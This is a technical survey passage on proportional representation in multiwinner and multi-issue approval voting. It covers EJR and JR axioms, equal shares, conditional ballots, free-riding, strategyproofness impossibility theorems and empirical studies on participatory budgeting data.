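The rule fails global EJR in an election with ten voters and ten identical rounds. Three voters approve {a, b}, four approve {a, c}, two approve {b, c} and one approves {b}. The rule alternates between a and b, so the first three voters approve every decision and each of the others approves only five. But six voters approve c in every round, so global EJR requires that at least one of them approve six or more decisions. Nobody knows whether any rule without foresight can meet global EJR. Chandak and colleagues prove that such a rule would give a committee monotone rule with the corresponding guarantee for single committees, and whether such a committee rule exists is a major open problem.

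**Equal shares** gives each of n voters a budget of 1 and sets the price of a decision at n/T, where T is the number of rounds. It can leave out a group that agrees only in early rounds. Suppose three voters make six decisions, at a price of 1/2 each. Voter 1 approves a in the first three rounds and nothing afterwards, while voters 2 and 3 approve b throughout. Voters 2 and 3 can share the price, so b wins every early round. When their money runs out, voter 1 still has her whole budget but approves nothing in the remaining rounds. Partial PJR entitles her to one of the first three decisions. The failure comes from the unspent money, since equal shares meets partial PJR whenever the voters can afford a decision in every round.

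Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues proved that no rule can always satisfy partial EJR without seeing future ballots, even if it knows the number of rounds, so the last gap in the table can't be closed. PAV satisfies partial EJR but needs all the ballots first, which is possible for a referendum with several propositions but not for a department that hires every year. Rules that keep track of who has won before also give voters a reason to withhold support from an option that will win anyway, which is known as free-riding.

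### Linked issues

The guarantees above assume that every combination of decisions is possible and that each voter's opinion on one issue doesn't depend on how the other issues are decided. Either assumption can fail, and the two failures cause different problems.

#### When some combinations are impossible

Suppose friends are planning a trip around the world with one city on each continent. Their budget and the available flights rule out some itineraries. *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, by Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro, studies decisions of this kind. Voters may submit ballots that aren't feasible as a whole, since they may not know the constraints when they vote.

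Constraints can make an ordinary proportional guarantee impossible to meet. Suppose a club must adopt exactly one of two proposals, so the feasible outcomes are 10 and 01. One voter wants 10 and the other wants 01. Each is half the electorate and would normally be entitled to one of the two issues, but either outcome gives one voter both issues and the other neither.

Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro therefore allow a group to complain only if reversing some of the decisions that all its members oppose leads to another feasible outcome, and the group is large enough for the number of decisions it reverses. In the club, the loser would have to reverse both decisions, which only a group of the whole electorate could do, so she has no valid complaint.

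Even this version of EJR is sometimes impossible to satisfy. In one of their examples, four voters decide eight yes/no issues, but only the outcomes 00000000, 00111111, 11111111 and 11000000 are feasible. Each voter wants a different one of the four. Whichever outcome wins, the voter who wanted its exact opposite gets her way on no issue. She is a quarter of the electorate, so she can claim two of the eight issues, and reversing the first two would give another feasible outcome. Every outcome therefore violates this version of EJR, even if we allow each claim to fall short by one issue.

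The constraints tie the first two issues together and the last six together, so the vote contains only two real choices. Claims, however, are calculated from all eight issues. SW-JR has a similar flaw, which Base EJR avoids.

Without constraints, equal shares comes close to the stronger standard for yes/no issues. If at least t × n/m voters agree on t issues, at least one of those voters wins at least t − 1 issues. With constraints, Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro let the price of a decision vary, because buying one decision may settle several. For example, if accepting a new stadium means accepting a new road, the stadium's supporters are deciding both issues. For constraints made up of simple implications like this, adapted versions of equal shares and MeCorA give approximate guarantees.

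Checking a result also takes longer. The method of Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro compares every pair of feasible outcomes to find all the groups that could move to another outcome. If a tight budget leaves 50 feasible outcomes, the method makes 2,450 comparisons. But 30 yes/no issues with one implication between two of them have about 800 million feasible outcomes, which is too many to compare in pairs.

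#### When opinions depend on other decisions

*On the Complexity of Winner Determination and Strategic Control in Conditional Approval Voting* (2022) describes three co-authors who must decide whether to look for more theorems before a deadline, whether to split their work into several papers, and whether to invite a fourth author. One of them might want to split the work only if they find more theorems, a condition that an ordinary approval ballot cannot express.

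A **conditional approval ballot** lets a voter express how her opinion on one issue depends on the results of others. She draws a graph with an arrow from one issue to another if her opinion on the second depends on the first. For each issue, she then lists what she approves under each combination of results on the issues that point to it. In *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (2024), she counts as dissatisfied on an issue if her list doesn't cover the combination that occurs. The ballots can become long, since an opinion that depends on ten yes/no issues needs up to 1,024 entries.

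These ballots can prevent the worst results of issue-wise majority. In the earlier example, a city could afford only two of three projects and the voters wanted 110, 101 and 011, but the outcome was 111, everybody's last choice. Suppose all three voters make project 3 depend on the other two and reject it if both pass. We can then choose the outcome that satisfies the most pairs of a voter and an issue. The outcome 110 satisfies seven of the nine pairs and 111 only four, so 110 wins. However, 110 is voter 1's favourite, and it wins because project 3 depends on the others. The direction of the arrows therefore affects the outcome, as the order of the agenda does in sequential voting.

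With unconditional ballots, issue-wise majority maximises the number of satisfied voters over all issues, and it takes one count per issue. With conditional ballots, this maximisation is NP-hard, even if each voter's ballot has only one arrow between issues. Suppose each voter cares about a single pair of issues and wants the two decisions to differ. The best outcome then splits the issues into "yes" and "no" so that as many of these pairs as possible are on opposite sides. This is the maximum cut problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

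Brill, Markakis, Papasotiropoulos and Peters extended PAV and equal shares to conditional ballots in 2023. Under certain assumptions, both rules still guarantee groups a fraction of their proportional claim, which depends on how many arrows meet at an issue and how many options each issue has. For PAV, the guarantee is weaker because the original proof relied on a reversed decision affecting a voter's score on that issue only. When opinions are linked, reversing a decision can also change whether she is satisfied on any issue that depends on it.

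Computing conditional equal shares is NP-hard even if all voters have the same graph. It takes polynomial time if they share a graph in which no issue depends on more than a fixed number of others, or if the linked issues form small separate clusters. Many real ballots probably fit the second case. In California's 2012 election, for example, the two tax measures for education would form a cluster, and a voter who wanted exactly one of them to pass could say so in two lines.

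## Can a rule resist strategic voting and still be efficient and proportional?

Proportional rules favour voters who have won little so far, so a voter can gain by seeming to have won less than she has, which is called **free-riding**. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, gives an example under Proportional Approval Voting (PAV). Five voters fill three seats, with three voters approving {a, b, c} and two approving {a, b, d}. The table shows what happens if voter 5, who approves {a, b, d}, votes for d alone.

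| Committee | PAV score, sincere ballots | PAV score, voter 5 approves only d |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 8.5 | 7 |
| {a, b, d} | 8.17 | 7.33 |
| {a, c, d} or {b, c, d} | 7.5 | 7 |

Her insincere ballot replaces c with d in the winning committee. Since a and b win without her support, she now has three approved winners instead of two. Dropping only a would not have been enough, because {a, b, c} would still have won by 8 points to 7.83. Adding candidates she doesn't approve would not have helped either, because it never does under PAV.

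If all five voters dropped the safe candidates, c and d would win, leaving one seat for a or b, and every voter would have two approved winners. With sincere ballots, three voters have three and the others have two, so universal free-riding would leave the majority worse off and the others no better off.

Quotas don't prevent strategic voting. Suppose four voters decide two propositions by SW-PAV, the version of PAV that counts a voter's winners across all sub-committees, and ties go to "yes". Everyone wants the first proposition to pass. Voters 1 and 2 want the second to fail, and voters 3 and 4 want it to pass, so it passes on the tie-break. If voter 1 votes against the first proposition, it still passes, but her vote on the second now adds a full point to the score for "no" instead of half a point. The second proposition then fails, so she gets the result she wants on both.

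The trick also works under Phragmén's rule, where voters earn money over time and buy the results they want. The other three voters pay for the first proposition at time 1/3, and voter 1 keeps her money. She and voter 2 can then afford "no" on the second proposition at time 2/3, before its supporters can afford "yes" at time 5/6.

Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) studied two families of rules for sub-committees with one seat in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*. Thiele rules, which include PAV, score an outcome by how many wins each voter has. **Ordered weighted averaging** (OWA) rules sort the voters from least to most satisfied and maximise a weighted sum of their satisfactions. Leximin, for example, puts nearly all the weight on the worst-off. Free-riding can succeed under every rule in these families that gives extra weight to less satisfied voters, and also under the versions that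 decide one issue at a time. Only equal weights prevent it, and they make the rule the same as separate approval voting. Lackner and colleagues note that Barrot, Lang and Yokoo (2017) had already observed that rules further from equal weights are more open to manipulation in general.

### Strategyproof rules decide each issue separately

Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou characterised the strategyproof rules for yes/no issues in *Voting by Committees* (1991). In their model, voters with separable preferences can choose any set of objects, as when club members decide which applicants to admit, with no limit on places. Each applicant is then a yes/no issue.

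If every combination of objects can win under some ballots, a rule is strategyproof exactly when each object has a fixed list of **winning coalitions** and wins if the voters who want it form one of them. A winning coalition must stay winning when more voters join it. For instance, an applicant might need the support of any three members, or of the founder and one other. If the rule treats all voters and all objects alike, every object needs the same number of supporters, such as half the voters.

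"Committee" in their title means one of these lists of coalitions, not an elected body. The condition that every combination can win is also necessary, because a vote between two fixed packages, 111 and 000, is strategyproof without deciding each issue separately. That vote can never produce 110.

Michel Le Breton and Arunava Sen extended the result to issues with more than two options in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability* (1999). If voters may have a sufficiently wide range of strict, separable preferences, a strategyproof rule must decide each issue using only the voters' rankings of the options on that issue. If each issue has three or more options and voters may rank them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for single-winner elections then implies that each issue has a dictator. They also show that separability can't be relaxed much, because once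 the permitted preferences go beyond a certain broad class, only an overall dictatorship is strategyproof.

#### Why not repair the inefficient outcomes?

Deciding each issue by majority can produce 111 even when everyone prefers 000, because different voters care most about different issues. One repair is to ask voters how much weight they give each issue, and switch to the opposite outcome whenever everyone prefers it. Suppose the voters' true preferences are as follows.

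| Voter | Favourite outcome | Weights on issues 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 101 | 1, 3, 1 |
| 3 | 011 | 3, 1, 1 |

The majority outcome is 011. It is voter 3's favourite, so the rule doesn't switch, and voter 1 has a satisfaction of 2. But if voter 1 claims that her favourite is 110, the majority outcome becomes 111. According to the ballots, everyone prefers 000 to 111, so the rule switches to 000, which raises voter 1's true satisfaction to 4.

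#### Minorities under separate decisions

Rules that decide each issue separately and treat voters alike also fail to protect minorities. Suppose each proposition has its own threshold of yes votes, and two halves of the electorate disagree on everything. Half the votes either meet a proposition's threshold or don't, so the same answer wins whichever half supports it. If one half wants the other answer every time, it loses on every proposition. With two or more propositions, this violates weak-SW-JR, which guarantees some representation to any group of n/k voters that agrees on every issue. The same argument applies to any smaller group.

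A strategyproof rule cannot be both efficient and proportional when voters can have any separable preferences. Letting one voter decide every issue is strategyproof and efficient but ignores everyone else. If there are as many issues as voters and each voter decides one, the rule is strategyproof and every voter gets their way on at least one issue, but the outcome can be inefficient.

### An impossibility theorem for approval ballots

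Approval ballots also presuppose separable preferences, as Lackner and Skowron point out. But if voters only count their approved winners, each ballot goes with a single ranking of outcomes. A rule then has fewer kinds of lie to resist, so more rules might be strategyproof. Peters proved that this isn't enough for a single committee. His theorem uses three conditions:

- **Strategyproofness:** no voter can drop names from her sincere ballot and thereby keep all her approved winners and gain another.
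- **Proportionality:** suppose any two ballots are either identical or have no names in common. If at least n/k voters approve c and nobody else, c wins.
- **Weak efficiency:** a candidate whom nobody approves doesn't win if at least k candidates have some approvals.

No rule that always returns a single committee can be strategyproof, efficient and proportional if there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters divisible by the number of seats. The three conditions are weak. Justified representation (JR) implies the proportionality condition, and the strategyproofness condition covers only one way of lying.

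#### The smallest case

Three voters fill three seats from {a, b, c, d}, so exactly one candidate loses, and n/k = 1. If one voter approves only x and nobody else approves x, then x must win. Suppose first that the other two voters approve everyone except x. The proportionality condition then applies, so x wins. Now let those two voters cut their ballots down to their actual ballots, one voter at a time. If x lost at some point, the voter who had just cut her ballot would have gained by voting strategically, because all three candidates on her longer ballot would have won.

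The proof is shorter if we assume that the rule treats voters alike, so we do that in the table. Peters's proof doesn't need this assumption but takes six more steps.

| Row | Ballots | Loser | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab, c, d | b | c and d must win, so a or b loses; call the loser b |
| 2 | ab, ac, d | b | otherwise the voter with ac drops a and gets both, as in row 1 |
| 3 | b, ac, d | a | if c lost, the voter with ab in row 2 would drop a and get both |
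| 4 | b, ac, cd | a | otherwise the voter with cd drops c and gets both, as in row 3 |
| 5 | b, a, cd | c | if d lost, the voter with ac in row 4 would drop c and get both |
| 6 | b, ad, cd | c | otherwise the voter with ad drops d and gets both, as in row 5 |
| 7 | b, ad, c | d | if a lost, the voter with cd in row 6 would drop d and get both |
| 8 | ab, ad, c | d | otherwise the voter with ab drops a and gets both, as in row 7 |

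In row 8, the voter who approves a and d gets only a. If she drops a from her ballot, the ballots become those in row 1, where a and d both win. So she can gain by lying, and no rule meets the conditions.

#### How a computer found the proof

Peters used a **SAT solver**, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. For each set of ballots and each possible committee, the formula has a variable that is true if the rule elects that committee from those ballots. In the smallest case, each of the three voters has 14 possible ballots of one to three names. The 2,744 combinations of ballots, with four possible committees each, allow about 10^1652 rules. Without checking each rule separately, the solver showed that the formula has no solution. Another program then reduced the formula to a small set of contradictory clauses, which Peters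 turned into a proof that people can check.

SAT solvers become slow when there are many voters, which is why *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* uses mixed-integer linear programming instead. Peters therefore extends the result by hand, showing that a rule for a larger election would yield one for a smaller election:

- **Seats:** add a voter and a new candidate whom only she approves. The candidate must win, so the other winners form a committee with one seat fewer.
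- **Voters:** replace each voter with the same number of identical copies.
- **Candidates:** add candidates whom nobody approves. Weak efficiency keeps them from winning.

The original 2018 version did not include weak efficiency. Three researchers found the gap, and Peters added the condition in 2020.

The copying step works only if k divides the number of voters. For other numbers, the solver found rules that meet the conditions in small cases, and Peters leaves open whether such rules exist for large electorates. The impossibility holds for three or more seats and at least k² voters if the proportionality condition is strengthened so that c must win whenever more than n/(k + 1) voters approve only c, whatever the others approve.

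### Variations on the theorem

Conal Duddy had published an earlier impossibility in *Electing a representative committee by approval ballot* (2014), for two seats and three candidates. It combines three axioms:

- For any candidates x, y and z, there is some number n such that {y, z} doesn't win when n voters approve {x} and n + 1 approve {y, z}.
- If all supporters of x also approve y, and y has other supporters too, {x, z} doesn't win.
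- The rule meets a strategyproofness condition similar to Peters' but weaker.

JR does not imply the first axiom. With two seats, n voters are just short of the quota of (2n + 1)/2, so JR allows {y, z} to win.

Peters' theorem covers only rules that always return one committee, but most rules sometimes return a tie. In *Analysing Irresolute Multiwinner Voting Rules with Approval Ballots via SAT Solving*, Kluiving, de Vries and colleagues proved a similar impossibility for rules that allow ties. No such rule can be strategyproof, Pareto efficient and minimally proportional when there are k ≥ 3 seats and k divides the number of voters. Minimal proportionality is Peters' second condition, applied to every tied committee. The result holds even if voters lie only for a clear gain, meaning that every committee in the new set of tied committees is at least as good for the voter as every committee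 in the old set, and at least one is better than one in the old set.

Strategyproofness and proportionality also conflict when voters approve parties, which can win several seats each, although Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022) expected this setting to be easier. A rule is strategyproof here if no voter can win more seats for the parties they approve by casting a different ballot of any kind. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* shows that no rule that treats voters alike is strategyproof and gives a seat to every party that at least n/k voters approve exclusively, if there are at least three seats, more parties than seats, and a number of voters divisible by 2k.

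The solver took less than a minute on a formula with about 21 million constraints, but the smallest contradiction it found involved 635 sets of ballots. That is too many for a written proof, so Delemazure and colleagues verified the theorem with the proof checker Isabelle.

The result is a little surprising. Party-approval elections behave much like dividing a budget among parties, as Gölz and Yaghoubizade (2026) found for proportionality axioms in *Approval-Based Apportionment*, and strategyproofness and proportionality are compatible when the budget shares can be fractions.

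### Sub-committees with one, two or more seats

Peters' theorem also limits rules for sub-committee voting. Suppose a sub-committee has at least three seats and more candidates than seats, and the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats. If all voters approve only candidates for this sub-committee, the other sub-committees don't matter. IW-JR, which applies JR to each sub-committee separately, then implies Peters' proportionality condition. So no strategyproof rule can always satisfy IW-JR and also avoid electing candidates whom nobody approves when approved candidates for the same sub-committee are available.

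Strategyproofness and IW-JR are easier to combine when sub-committees are small. With one seat, IW-JR applies only when all voters approve the same candidate, and separate approval voting then elects someone they all approve. With two seats and an odd number of voters, any group that IW-JR protects contains more than half the electorate. A majority therefore approves the group's shared candidate, and the most-approved candidate must also have a majority. Any two majorities overlap, so someone in the group approves a winner. A society with 101 members can therefore fill any number of one-seat and two-seat sub-committees by separate approval voting, which is strategyproof, and always meet IW-JR.

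This guarantee is weak, since 50 of the 101 members can still lose every seat. Weak-SW-JR would protect them if they agreed on every sub-committee, but the theorems above don't settle whether a strategyproof rule can meet it when each sub-committee has one seat and voters only count their wins. The theorem of Barberà and colleagues assumes that voters may weight issues differently, and Peters' theorem applies only when some sub-committee has at least three seats.

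### Ways around the conflict

**Lotteries** give up certainty. One version draws a voter at random for each proposition and lets her decide it. She has no reason to lie, and a united 40% of the voters can expect to win four propositions out of ten, with only about a 0.6% chance of winning none. But different voters may decide different propositions, so the combined outcome can be inefficient. Drawing one voter to decide everything avoids this if she has a definite opinion on each proposition, but the minority then has a 60% chance of losing them all. Lotteries don't fully solve the problem, because Duddy's theorem also covers rules that return probabilities over committees.

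**Restricted ballots** make proportionality and strategyproofness compatible if each voter can support only one party, since voting for another party can only help a rival. A milder restriction assumes that the candidates can be ordered, perhaps from left to right, so that every voter approves an unbroken run of them. Peters used a solver and found no impossibility for such ballots in small cases, but he doesn't give a practical rule.

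A weaker form of strategyproofness protects only voters who approve none of the winners. Delemazure and colleagues prove that Chamberlin–Courant is the only Thiele rule that satisfies it and gives a seat to any party with n/k exclusive supporters. Under this rule, an unrepresented voter's sincere ballot already gives one point, the most any ballot can give, to every committee that includes someone she approves. It gives the winning committee no points, so she can't lower its score by voting differently. PAV fails this requirement, as do the sequential Thiele rules other than approval voting.

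There is little room to weaken proportionality further, because Peters' condition already protects only groups whose members all approve the same single candidate, and only in elections where no two different ballots overlap. Separate approval voting fails even this condition.

### How risky is free-riding?

A theorem that some voter could gain by lying doesn't establish how often voters could do so, or whether they would know. Under PAV and other rules that optimise the whole outcome, the winners are already hard to compute. Lackner and colleagues prove that even a voter who knows her candidate will win can't efficiently tell whether he would still win without her vote. Modern solvers can handle many such problems, but a voter who uses one might as well search for the best lie of any kind, not just check whether she can withhold that vote.

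Sequential rules are easier to predict, but free-riding can backfire under them. In the next example, five voters decide five issues one after another. At each step, the rule makes the worst-off voter as satisfied as possible and breaks ties in favour of a.

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | b | b | b |
| 2 | b | a | a | b | a |
| 3 | b | a | a | c | b |
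| 4 | a | a | b | a | b |
| 5 | a | a | b | a | b |
| Winner, sincere ballots | a | a | a | b | b |
| Winner, voter 1 votes b on issue 2 | a | a | b | a | a |

Everyone approves a on issue 2, so voter 1 can vote for b there without changing the outcome. She then seems worse off than the others, so she wins issue 3. After that she is no longer the only worst-off voter, and she loses the last two issues on tie-breaks, ending up with two wins instead of three. The same thing can happen under sequential PAV, where it is also NP-complete to tell whether a voter can gain by free-riding. Under leximin, free-riding never leaves the free-rider worse off.

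Lackner and colleagues also simulated 1,000 elections with 20 voters, 20 issues and four candidates per issue. They placed voters and candidates at random in a square, and each voter approved the nearest candidates. Of the free-riding opportunities that made any difference to the voter, an average of 3.7% hurt her under sequential PAV and 17.2% under sequential leximin. They call this risk considerable, but 3.7% doesn't seem like much of a deterrent.

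Lack of information is probably a better safeguard against strategic voting, because the simulations assume that a voter knows everyone else's ballots. In a small department, colleagues might also notice if someone opposed a candidate she obviously likes. In a large electorate, a single ballot rarely changes anything, so the main danger is a party that tells its supporters to leave a safe candidate off their ballots. The simulations don't cover this case. The party would have to judge how many supporters will follow the advice, because if too many do, the safe candidate loses.

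## How much do the representation axioms restrict and cost in practice?

Separate approval voting is strategyproof, and no rule elects winners with more approvals in total. A society that wants proportional representation therefore gives up strategyproofness and some approvals. Suppose 100 voters fill ten seats on a single committee. Sixty approve one set of ten candidates, and the other 40 approve a different set of ten. The table lists the larger group's seats first.

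| Split of the seats | Total approvals | Voters with an approved winner | JR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 600 | 60 | no | no |
| 9–1 | 580 | 100 | yes | no |
| 6–4 | 520 | 100 | yes | yes |

JR requires only one seat for the 40 voters, which lowers the total by 20 approvals, or about 3%. EJR requires the 6–4 split, which lowers it by 80 approvals, or 13%. With two groups like these, the loss from a proportional split is at most about 17%, reached when the larger group has about 71% of the voters.

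### The worst case

The loss of approvals can be much larger when the voters outside the largest bloc each approve a different candidate. Suppose 100 voters fill 100 seats, so JR requires every voter to approve at least one winner. Ten voters approve the same 100 candidates, and each of the other 90 approves only one candidate, whom nobody else approves. Electing the ten voters' candidates gives 10 × 100 = 1,000 approvals. JR requires all 90 individual candidates to win, which leaves ten seats for the ten voters' candidates, so the total is only 90 + 10 × 10 = 190.

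The example, from Lackner and Skowron, shows that JR can divide the total number of approvals by about √k/2, which is 5 for 100 seats. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Price of Justified Representation* that it can't be much worse for large committees. The 81% loss is less alarming than it sounds, because the higher total came entirely from ten people with 100 winners each, while the other 90 people had none.

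The proof runs greedy Chamberlin–Courant until no candidate represents n/k new voters, and then fills the open seats by approvals.

- If about 2√k or more seats are still open, the committee includes the 2√k most-approved candidates. They account for at least a share 2/√k of the highest possible total, so the total falls by a factor of at most √k/2.
- If only x√k seats are open, with x below 2, the other winners represent nearly all the voters. The first winner, who is also the most popular candidate, can then have at most about xn/√k supporters, since the later winners each needed n/k new ones. The highest possible total is therefore at most about xn√k, while the greedy committee gets about (1 + x²)n if the top candidates are all that popular. The ratio x√k/(1 + x²) is largest at x = 1, where it is √k/2.

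For EJR, the worst-case factor lies between √k/2 and √k + 2.

JR does not lower the maximum number of voters with at least one approved winner, because Chamberlin–Courant reaches that maximum and always meets JR. EJR can lower it by up to a quarter. Suppose 20 voters fill ten seats. Ten voters approve the same five candidates, and each of the other ten approves one candidate nobody else approves. EJR requires all five shared candidates to win, so the committee represents only 10 + 5 = 15 voters. Electing one shared candidate and nine of the others would represent 19.

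The loss can't exceed a quarter because we can serve the cohesive groups first and use the remaining seats to represent as many new voters as possible. If the cohesive groups take a share α of the seats, they contain at least a share α of the voters. The remaining seats can represent at least a share 1 − α of the voters outside these groups whom the best committee would represent. The full committee therefore represents at least α + (1 − α)² of the maximum, and this fraction is never below 3/4.

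Finding the JR committee with the most approvals is NP-hard, and so is getting within a factor of k^(1/2 − ε) of it, for any ε > 0. One can see this by treating some voters as towns and some candidates as roads, each approved by the two towns it joins. If n/k = 2, JR requires that at least one of the two towns on every road approves a winner. The remaining seats can go to candidates with far more support, so the committee with the most approvals includes as few roads as possible. Finding the smallest set of roads that meets the JR requirement is a known hard problem. Elkind and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method for voters and candidates that can be arranged along a line.

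#### The cost in simulations

Typical losses are much lower. Elkind and colleagues simulated 100 elections from each of three models, with 100 voters, 100 candidates, ten seats and an average of ten approvals per voter.

| How voters approve candidates | Approvals lost by requiring JR | Approvals lost by representing as many voters as possible |
|---|---|---|
| independently at random | none | 12% |
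| those nearby on a line | about 4% | 21.5% |
| those nearby in a square | about 1.5% | 25% |

If we already want to represent at least 80% of the voters the best committee could reach, also requiring JR causes no further loss in any of the three models, partly because JR is a weak requirement.

### How many committees pass?

In 2019, Robert Bredereck and colleagues measured how much the axioms restrict the choice of committee by counting the committees that satisfy them in simulated elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. Most committees met EJR in most of these elections, and the researchers concluded that it was quite easy to satisfy. *Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation* (2021) notes that committees that met JR very often met EJR too. Brill and Peters found in 2023 that EJR+ is considerably harder to satisfy, but more than half of all committees still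 met it in a large part of their simulations.

A random committee can pass JR even when about a third of the voters approve none of its members. Suppose 100 voters each approve each of 100 candidates with probability 10%, and we draw ten winners at random. About 35 voters then have no approved winner. The committee fails JR only if at least ten of them approve the same losing candidate, and on average a losing candidate has 3.5 supporters among them. About four in five random committees therefore pass.

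So a rule that passes JR in 80% of such simulations does no better than choosing committees at random. JR can still matter when most random committees pass it, because the few that fail may include the one a voting rule elects. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, only two of the 184,756 possible committees fail JR, the ones that give every seat to one group, and approval voting elects one of them. EJR is much more selective there, since only the 24% of committees with a 6–4 split satisfy it.

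#### Real ballots

Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, repeated the count with real ballots. They used 369 participatory budgeting votes from Pabulib, a public library of such data, each with 69 to 95,899 voters and 7 to 138 projects. They ignored the projects' costs and treated each vote as a committee election with half as many seats as candidates. For each election, they drew random committees until 5,000 met the axiom, then divided 5,000 by the number of draws to estimate the share of committees that meet it. The sampling finished within the time limit for 360 of the elections.

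In about a quarter of the elections, more than 95% of committees met EJR+, but in 56 elections at most 5% did. In 24 elections, at most a quarter of committees met even JR. Some committee met JR but not EJR+ in 275 elections, and the two axioms allowed the same committees in 70. The other 24 could not be solved in the time allowed.

The number of seats strongly affects how restrictive the axioms are. Adding seats lowers the threshold n/k, so more groups have a claim, but a random committee also represents more voters. In one Warsaw district's 2017 vote, raising the number of seats to 19 brought another candidate up to the threshold, and the share of committees that passed changed abruptly. Boehmer and colleagues set the number of seats to half the number of candidates because this gave the most elections in which EJR+ excluded a noticeable share of committees. Their figures therefore show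 how restrictive the axioms can be on real opinions, but may overstate the restriction when there are fewer seats.

Even a restrictive axiom can leave quite different committees to choose from. In 329 of the 369 elections, two committees with no member in common both met JR. The same was true of EJR+ in 189 of the 269 elections that the researchers could solve.

The number of approvals a candidate receives also doesn't reliably show how much voters need her for fair representation. In one Warsaw election, a candidate with a middling number of approvals belonged to every sampled committee that met JR, presumably because she had supporters whom nobody else could represent. Yet equal shares often elected more than 90% of the candidates that approval voting would have elected. Proportional rules seem to find the proportional committees that are close to the popular ones, which helps explain why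 they give up so little in practice.

### Asking for more than the axioms do

If JR is often easy to meet, the threshold can be lowered. For any set of ballots, some committee meets EJR+ even if a group needs only slightly more than the Droop quota, n/(k + 1). No lower threshold works in every election, but one may work in some elections. In *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting*, Becker and Frank (2025) therefore look for the lowest threshold that some committee can meet, given the ballots.

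They describe a company with four offices that elects a committee of three. Each office has a manager, a salesperson, an engineer and two working students. Everyone approves their office's representative, and the managers, salespeople and engineers also approve a representative for their role. JR only protects groups of at least n/k = 20/3 voters who approve a common candidate, and no candidate has more than five supporters, so JR allows any committee. PAV and Chamberlin–Courant elect three office representatives, which leaves out all five people in the fourth office. Electing the three role representatives instead leaves out the eight students, but no more than two of them approve the same candidate.

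Becker and Frank consider the role representatives fairer, because no large united group goes unrepresented. This seems debatable, since choosing them leaves eight people without an approved winner instead of five. Lowering the threshold protects groups that agree, sometimes at the expense of a larger number of people who don't.

A committee can sometimes avoid leaving out a group with a shared candidate without leaving out more voters overall. Suppose 36 voters sit in a 6 × 6 grid and fill five seats. Each row has a candidate approved by its six voters, and so does each of the first five columns. Electing five row candidates leaves out six voters who all approve the same candidate. Electing the five column candidates also leaves out six voters, but no two of them approve the same candidate. All the usual rules, including PAV, equal shares and Phragmén's rule, may elect the row candidates,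 and a small change to the example makes them do so without a tie.

Becker and Frank simulated 6,400 elections from each of two models, with at most 60 voters and 15 candidates. The lowest achievable threshold for EJR was often less than half of n/k. PAV, equal shares and Phragmén's rule usually came fairly close to this minimum, but in some elections their threshold was more than four times as high. Finding the lowest threshold is NP-hard even for JR. Becker and Frank did not test the rules on real ballots.

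### Real budget votes

Skowron tested his rules for general constraints on more than 1,300 participatory budgeting votes from Pabulib, this time with the projects' costs. He assumed that a voter's satisfaction from an approved project equals its cost. The tests covered PropRank, the generalised method of equal shares and several variants of both, as well as rules designed for budgets. One of the budget rules was the greedy rule, which funds the projects with the highest total satisfaction and skips any that no longer fit the budget.

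Equal shares with bounded overspending (BOS), adapted to general constraints, was one of the best performers. It can fund a project even if its supporters can cover only part of the cost, but it prefers projects whose supporters can pay in full. The table compares BOS with the greedy rule. It counts violations of a version of EJR+ for budgets, averaged over votes.

| Projects in the vote | Satisfaction under BOS, as a share of greedy | Voters with no funded project: greedy | Voters with no funded project: BOS | EJR+ violations: greedy | EJR+ violations: BOS |
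|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 92% | 20.6% | 21.0% | 0.17 | 0.033 |
| 11 to 30 | 89% | 19.1% | 15.2% | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| more than 30 | 88% | 19.9% | 13.3% | 2.9 | 0.005 |

In large votes, BOS left out a third fewer voters than the greedy rule but gave 12% less satisfaction. In small votes, it left out slightly more voters, and its only advantage was fewer violations. One version of generalised equal shares had almost no violations at any size, but it gave 80% to 86% as much satisfaction as the greedy rule.

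These comparisons use the same ballots for every rule, although a proportional rule might have encouraged voters to free-ride. Counting funded projects instead of adding up their costs would also favour rules that fund many small projects.

### Several sub-committees

All these experiments concern one committee or one budget. Kwacz and colleagues list real elections with quotas, such as the gender and geographical quotas for the World Athletics Council, but they tested their rule for ranked ballots on single committees. In 1,070 Scottish local elections, the rule achieved 97% of the highest possible score, under a scoring system that gives a candidate more points the higher a voter ranks her. The simulations of electing ministers covered several one-seat offices but used artificial ballots.

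Some results on how much the representation axioms sacrifice carry over to sub-committees. Requiring IW-JR reduces the maximum total approvals by at most the factor that JR does in the worst-affected sub-committee, and not at all when each sub-committee has one seat. Requiring weak-SW-JR never reduces the maximum number of voters with an approved winner, because the swap argument for Chamberlin–Courant and JR still works when a group with a claim has a commonly approved candidate in every subset.

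Unlike JR for a single committee, IW-JR can reduce the number of voters who have an approved winner. In the earlier election, SW-PAV gave all 12 voters an approved winner, but meeting IW-JR left three of them without one.

How much the axioms restrict the choice depends on how the seats are divided. Suppose again that 60 voters support one slate for ten seats and 40 support a rival slate, and each group has exactly enough candidates to fill every sub-committee. The table gives the share of all possible outcomes that meet each criterion.

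| Division of the ten seats | IW-JR | Weak-SW-JR | Base EJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| one committee of ten | 99.999% | 99.999% | 24% |
| two sub-committees of five | 98% | 99.997% | 24% |
| five sub-committees of two | 40% | 99.97% | 23% |
| ten sub-committees of one | 100% | 99.8% | 21% |

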